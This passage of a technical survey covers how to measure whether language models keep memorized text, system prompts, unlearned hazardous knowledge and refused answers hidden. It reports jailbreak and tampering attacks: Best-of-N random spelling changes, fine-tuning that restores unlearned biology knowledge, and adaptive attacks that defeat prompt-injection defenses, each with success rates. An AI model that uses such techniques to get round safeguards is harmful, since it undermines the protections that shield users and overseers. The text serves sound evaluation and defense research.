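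The provider also needs a list of forbidden questions, the harmful answers to each, and the beliefs that attackers might start with, because leakage is measured relative to a starting belief. Suppose an attacker has narrowed a dangerous procedure to two equally likely versions, and one ordinary textbook fact would settle which is right. That fact leaks log 2, or 0.69, to this attacker and almost nothing to a beginner. If the provider plans for every possible attacker, it has to treat many ordinary facts as dangerous, but if it leaves out the well-informed ones, the guarantee doesn't cover the people most able to do harm.

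A random password fits these requirements much better. It has one forbidden question with one correct answer, and an attacker initially gives the correct four-digit PIN a probability of 1 in 10,000. The operator would still have to find the most revealing request, which may look harmless. Fairoze and colleagues recovered such numbers by requesting lists and recipes.

### Comparing the guarantees

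A guarantee for a public assistant has to hold over many queries. A small limit on each reply works well against an attacker who wants a whole page in one reply, since a million attempts raise a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of success only to 1 in 10²¹. It gives little protection if the attacker collects a little information at a time. Information censorship accounts for those small gains, but the assistant answers less often as the number of queries grows.

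The guarantee from training with differential privacy still holds after the model's weights are released, but methods that act only on outputs, such as filters, fail. Vijayavallabh's output-only method is an exception because the safe model writes every draft and there is no hidden capable model to expose.

Neither differential privacy nor near access-freeness suits refused answers well. The two guarantees differ in what the developer must specify about the secret. Training with differential privacy requires only a definition of one record, while near access-freeness requires no description of the secret if the developer has a model that never learned it.

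| Guarantee | Many queries | Released weights | An imprecise definition of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy in training | Holds, with no further loss | Holds | Holds if the secret is in few records |
| Near access-freeness | Weakens, because the budgets add up | Fails | Holds for any wording, if a suitable reference model exists |
| Domain certification | Limits repeated attempts at one text, but not answers pieced together from permitted replies | Fails | Partly holds: the guide needs only permitted text, but the certificate covers sampled texts |
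| Information censorship | Holds for a set number of queries, at a growing cost to users | Fails | Fails without forbidden questions, answers and starting beliefs |

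## Can one evaluation method serve all four cases?

No formal guarantee covers all four cases, so developers also need tests that measure how well an output stays hidden. For any kind of secret, an evaluator can count how many attempts it takes to elicit it, tamper with the model, and let the attacker adapt to the defense. But the measure of success and the baseline have to change with the case.

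### Counting attempts

For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability q, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, because all n fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Solving for n gives the number of attempts needed for a chance of at least p:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

If q, the chance that one attempt produces the output, is 0.001, then 1,000 attempts give about a 63% chance of producing it at least once, and 2,302 attempts give a 90% chance. If a defense makes the output ten times rarer, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which may still be easy with an automated script.

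The prefix–suffix test for memorized text makes a single attempt, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) proposed *(n, p)-discoverable extraction* instead. A passage meets their definition if the probability that at least one of n randomly sampled attempts reproduces it is at least p. Researchers can calculate this probability without making all n attempts. They multiply the model's probabilities for the passage's tokens to get q, the probability that one attempt reproduces the passage, and then compute 1 − (1 − q)^n.

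In one example, the open model Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row and second for the next. The standard test takes the top-ranked token, so it went wrong there and never returned to the original text. Random sampling would reproduce the whole 50-token ending 16.2% of the time, so 13 attempts give about a 90% chance of extracting a passage that counts as safe under the standard test.

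Hayes and colleagues ran both tests on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which were in the models' training data. The standard test extracted 1.3% of the passages from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With unlimited attempts, the rates were 9.04% and 16.07%. These rates could go no higher because the sampling method discarded all but the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so many passages could never appear.

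For an attacker with few attempts, the standard test can overstate the risk. If success has to be almost certain (p = 0.999), an attacker needs more than 169 attempts per passage on Pythia 2.8B to match the standard test's rate of 1.3%. The choice of test also changed which of two similar models looked worse. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B on the standard test, but less on the new one at every number of attempts.

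Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, applied the same idea to unlearning. They score each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the forgotten answer it reveals, and define

leak@k = the expected value of max(S₁, …, S_k),

where S₁ to S_k are the scores of k independent replies. When every score is 0 or 1, this is the chance that at least one reply leaks, so for a single question it equals 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. To estimate it, they generate 200 replies to each question and calculate how often a random k of them would include a leak. If five of the 200 leak, for example, a random ten include at least one leak 23% of the time. On TOFU's fictitious authors, a model unlearned with NPO scored 0.206 for one reply and 0.745 for 128.

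For refused answers, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, randomly changing the spelling and capitalization. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form, 41% within 100 altered attempts and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% within 10,000. A run with 100 attempts per request cost $9 on GPT-4o and succeeded on half the requests. Over 500 attempts on three leading models, altered requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as unaltered ones.

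### When the formula misleads

The formula applies to one target with a fixed q, and averaging q over many targets gives the wrong answer. Suppose half of a set of requests succeed on 10% of attempts and the other half on 0.01%. After 100 attempts at each request, nearly all of the easy half and 1% of the hard half will have succeeded, or about 50% overall. Using the average q of about 5% in the formula would give 99%.

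Hughes and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the whole set. With S as the share of requests broken within N attempts, they found that

−log S ≈ a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each model. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final success rates, at up to 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which repeated the attack with 400 requests, disputes that any fixed curve of this kind holds. It attributes part of the curve's shape to the few hardest requests in a limited set, so a forecast far beyond the tested range could be badly wrong. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead treats q as an unknown that varies between requests and estimates its distribution from a smaller number of attempts.

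Attempts may also not be independent. If a model always picks the most likely token, sending it the same request 1,000 times amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes finding this problem in its own experiments and rerunning them all. It recommends dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts, which gives 1 when every reply is different.

An attacker who learns from each reply raises q, so the formula can underestimate their chances. A service that blocks suspicious accounts can stop attackers before they make n attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) adds that two attacks with the same number of attempts may require very different resources, for example if one uses a second model to write each request.

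Finally, an attacker has to recognize which answer is true. Suppose 1,000 attempts produce one true answer, and the attacker's check wrongly accepts 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 11 candidates, only one of which is right. Hayes and colleagues point out that if the answer is a phone or credit card number, an outside check can show which candidate is right.

Published success rates often don't show how many attempts were made at each request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined an earlier study in which one jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival on 31%. The first figure came from the best of 392 replies to each request, and the second from a single reply. With 392 attempts, even a jailbreak that works on a request 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once, so the comparison doesn't show which jailbreak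 is better.

### Tampering as a test

Sampling cannot reveal an output whose probability is close to zero on every input the evaluator tries. Che and colleagues tested whether tampering with a model better shows what a cleverer prompt might draw out of it. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions from each method's training run, which made 65 models with one that other researchers had released. They also tested nine existing versions of the same model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them.

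They ran 11 attacks on these models. Five searched for effective inputs, and the other six tampered with the model by disturbing its embeddings or internal activations, removing some of its weights, or fine-tuning it on harmless or biological text (for the refusing models, on examples of compliance). The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for four of the unlearning methods, using the best version from each. Guessing would score 25%.

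| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR, designed to resist tampering | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who tried only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly everything. TAR resisted tampering best, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step raised accuracy by over 25 points for six of the eight methods.

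To see how the attacks relate to one another, Che and colleagues then recorded how much each attack raised each unlearned model's score, giving more weight to models that had lost the hazardous knowledge without losing other abilities. They used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns in a large table of numbers, and found that three patterns explained 89% of the variation. Many more patterns would have been needed if the 11 attacks had exploited unrelated weaknesses. However, the 65 models are far from independent because they include several versions from each unlearning method.

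Three patterns explained 96% of the variation in jailbreak success across the nine other models. That is less striking, because nine models can produce at most eight patterns. The researchers also analysed the two groups separately, so the result doesn't show that unlearned and refusing models have the same three weaknesses.

Fine-tuning attacks usually give evaluators a conservative estimate of what prompts could reveal, meaning one that errs on the side of overstating it. On 64 of the 65 unlearned models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best input attack, and on 60 of the 65 it did at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute. The exceptions show that the estimate is not a strict upper limit. Gentler tampering, such as removing weights or fine-tuning on harmless text, was better at predicting which models would be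 vulnerable to prompts.

A developer can use this test even for a model that customers will reach only through a website, because the developer has the weights. But fine-tuning on biology papers could teach a model some of the answers, a problem the held-out-facts test avoids. Che and colleagues tested only one base model and didn't test memorized text or system prompts. Fine-tuning can restore memorized text, but nobody has shown that it gives a similarly conservative estimate there. A system prompt isn't in the weights, so the evaluator would first have to put a known prompt in the context.

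The result of a tampering test also depends on how hard evaluators try and how much loss of general knowledge they allow. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of training settings for each attack on each model, and they limited how much general knowledge the model could lose. Without that limit, the settings that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful cut its knowledge score from 59% to 18%. TamperBench's experiments cover refusals, not unlearning, although its designers say evaluators could use it for models that lack the hazardous knowledge.

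### Attacks that adapt to the defense

Many researchers test new defenses against a fixed set of old attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed how misleading this can be in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They attacked 12 published defenses, adapting their methods to each one. Their automated attacks repeatedly propose inputs, score the results and use the best inputs to propose more. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants.

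All 12 defenses failed, most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates in the original evaluations were near zero for the majority. Two defenses that rely on carefully arranged prompts let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but over 95% of adaptive ones. The most resistant detector failed 71% of the time. Another defense, MELON, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95% of the time against one who knew how it worked.

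How well circuit breaking appears to work depends on how it is tested. Its developers reported that attacks on a protected Llama 3 model had an average success rate of 3.8% across their ten tests. Hughes and colleagues broke the same kind of model on 52% of requests with 10,000 random variations. Nasr and colleagues reached 100% with an attack that adapted to the model's replies.

Most of the 12 defenses target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an assistant reads for someone else. The direct evidence on refused answers comes mainly from circuit breaking and one of the prompt-based defenses. The lesson should still apply to the other cases, because an evaluator learns little from a fixed list of attacks about what a determined person would try next. For example, the filter that caught copied system prompts missed translated ones.

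Adaptive testing also has limits. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could fail, not how much work breaking it would take. A defense that fails after days of effort may still deter most attackers. Their automated search also missed weaknesses that people found. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time.

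### One test for several hiding places

*K-Bench*, by Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), comes closest to a single test for several of the cases. They put an invented personal detail, such as a date of birth, in exactly one place: the model's weights, its prompt or a store of documents it can search. They then question an agent, a model that can use tools, and look for the detail in its final answer, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and other outputs.

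When the secret was in the prompt or the document store, the agent exposed it on 22–86% of queries. The unlearning benchmarks TOFU and MUSE missed these leaks because they test only the weights. None of 20 published unlearning methods demonstrably removed the secret when it was in the weights. Yu and colleagues count a leak even if the secret appears only in a tool's result, which a customer may never see, so the rates apply to an observer who can read everything the agent produces.

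One test can cover all these places because a date of birth is a short, fixed string that software can recognize wherever it appears. Yu and colleagues still score each place separately, since a method that edits the weights can't remove a secret from the prompt. Their approach would work for passwords and phone numbers but not for refused answers.

### What counts as success

Even within unlearning, Reisizadeh and colleagues needed several measures. For questions about news articles, which have short answers, they counted how many of the correct words appeared in the reply. TOFU's answers are full sentences, and a reply could share most of the words but get the important fact wrong, so they used a language model to decide whether the reply implied the true answer. On WMDP, a model could choose the wrong multiple-choice option and still reveal hazardous information in its explanation.

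Harmfulness is even harder to judge. TamperBench includes four measures of it, and Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering made models more harmful, the other three correlated with their main one at only 0.54 to 0.71. The test requests may also be poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published set of 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps.

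They also show how a judge's mistakes distort a success rate. If α is the true rate, a judge that recognizes a share t of real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of failures will report, on average,

t × α + f × (1 − α).

Suppose attacks on two models both succeed half the time. On the first model, the judge labels 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes, so it reports a 60% success rate. On the second, it labels 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, so it reports 46%. The first model looks much less safe, even though the judge classifies 80% of replies from each model correctly.

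Repeated attempts on a request make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, after 100 attempts it will report a success on about 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues read every reply their automated judge flagged.

To compare an unlearned model with a retrained one, an evaluator has to choose which property should match. TOFU compares the two models' distributions of scores on the forgotten questions. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tested 12 unlearning methods and found that behaviour can match while the internal changes differ greatly. It measured how much unlearning altered the sensitivity of a model's predictions to its weights. For RMU on Llama 3.1 8B, the change was 7.05% on hazardous text, 6.04% on related science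 that the model was supposed to keep, and 0.24% on general text. RMU would therefore look well targeted if hazardous text were compared only with general text.

### What to compare the result with

The table shows leak@k on TOFU for five models. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method. It samples the model repeatedly during unlearning and adds any leaks to the forget set.

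| Model | 1 reply | 16 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The retrained model never saw the forget set, but it "leaked" more than the BLUR-NPO model because a model can guess correctly by chance when it has 128 attempts. In another test, a retrained model guessed the new number of a Polish bus route within 64 attempts. Only the difference between NPO and the retrained model, 0.123 at 128 replies, suggests that NPO left knowledge behind. RULE's score is excellent if the developer wants the model never to give these answers, but RULE has suppressed too much if the developer wants the model to behave as though it had never seen the data.

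A model retrained without the data is a suitable baseline only when the goal is to delete a defined set of data. Ataee and Triantafillou consider TOFU and the news articles in MUSE close to that goal. The other cases need different comparisons.

| Case | Measure of success | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized book page | Amount of text reproduced nearly word for word | Similar text that was not in the training data |
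| System prompt | Closeness to the true prompt; an exact match for a password | The same model without that prompt |
| Unlearned personal record | Distance from the retrained model's behaviour | A model retrained without the record |
| Unlearned hazardous knowledge | Correct answers, and how useful they are | The original model, and the score from guessing |
| Refused request | Harmfulness and accuracy of the answer | The plain request, sent equally often; the same model without refusal training |

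For memorized text, Hayes and colleagues repeated their test on emails that Pythia had not seen. At p = 0.9, 500,000 attempts per passage reproduced only 0.3% of these emails, compared with 4.4% of the training passages. Chance therefore explains little of what they extracted. Ahmed and colleagues tested a newly published novel for the same reason.

For jailbreaks, a plain request is a strong baseline when it is repeated. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with settings that made its replies more varied, and succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model and most of the others less than 60%, though the two studies used different judges. A model's starting point matters for tampering as well. Mistral-7B-Instruct had one of the highest harmfulness scores in TamperBench after tampering,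 0.90, but it had scored 0.64 before tampering.

### What a comparable report should state

A single score for all four cases would mix copied words, correct answers and judgements of harm. Evaluators can still describe their tests in the same terms. Together, these studies suggest that a report should state at least:

- what access the attacker had, including whether they could change the weights;
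- how many attempts they made on each target, and whether one success was enough;
- whether they knew about the defense and adapted the attack to it;
- what baseline they used, and how it scored under the same procedure;
- how they decided that an attempt had succeeded, with the judge's error rates for each model and attack.

The table describes four of the studies in these terms.

| Study | Access | Attempts | Adaptation | Baseline | Success check |
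|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues, memorized text | Black-box attacker; researchers calculate q from token probabilities | Any n, with the chance of success stated | None | Unseen emails | Exact match of 50 tokens |
| Reisizadeh and colleagues, unlearning on TOFU | Black-box, with a choice of sampling settings | 1 to 128 | None | Retrained model | A model decides whether the reply implies the true answer |
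| Hughes and colleagues, refused answers | Black-box | Up to 10,000 | Random changes, not designed for the defense | The plain request | Automated judge, then human review |
| Che and colleagues, unlearned biology | White-box for tampering | Up to 16 training steps for fine-tuning | Standard attacks, run on each model | Original model and guessing | Correct letter on WMDP |

None of these four studies tested system prompts, but a shop could report its own test in the same way. The shop might give its assistant a known prompt and let testers who understand the filter send up to 1,000 messages each. It would then run the same attacks on the assistant without the prompt, and have someone compare every recovered text with the known prompt.
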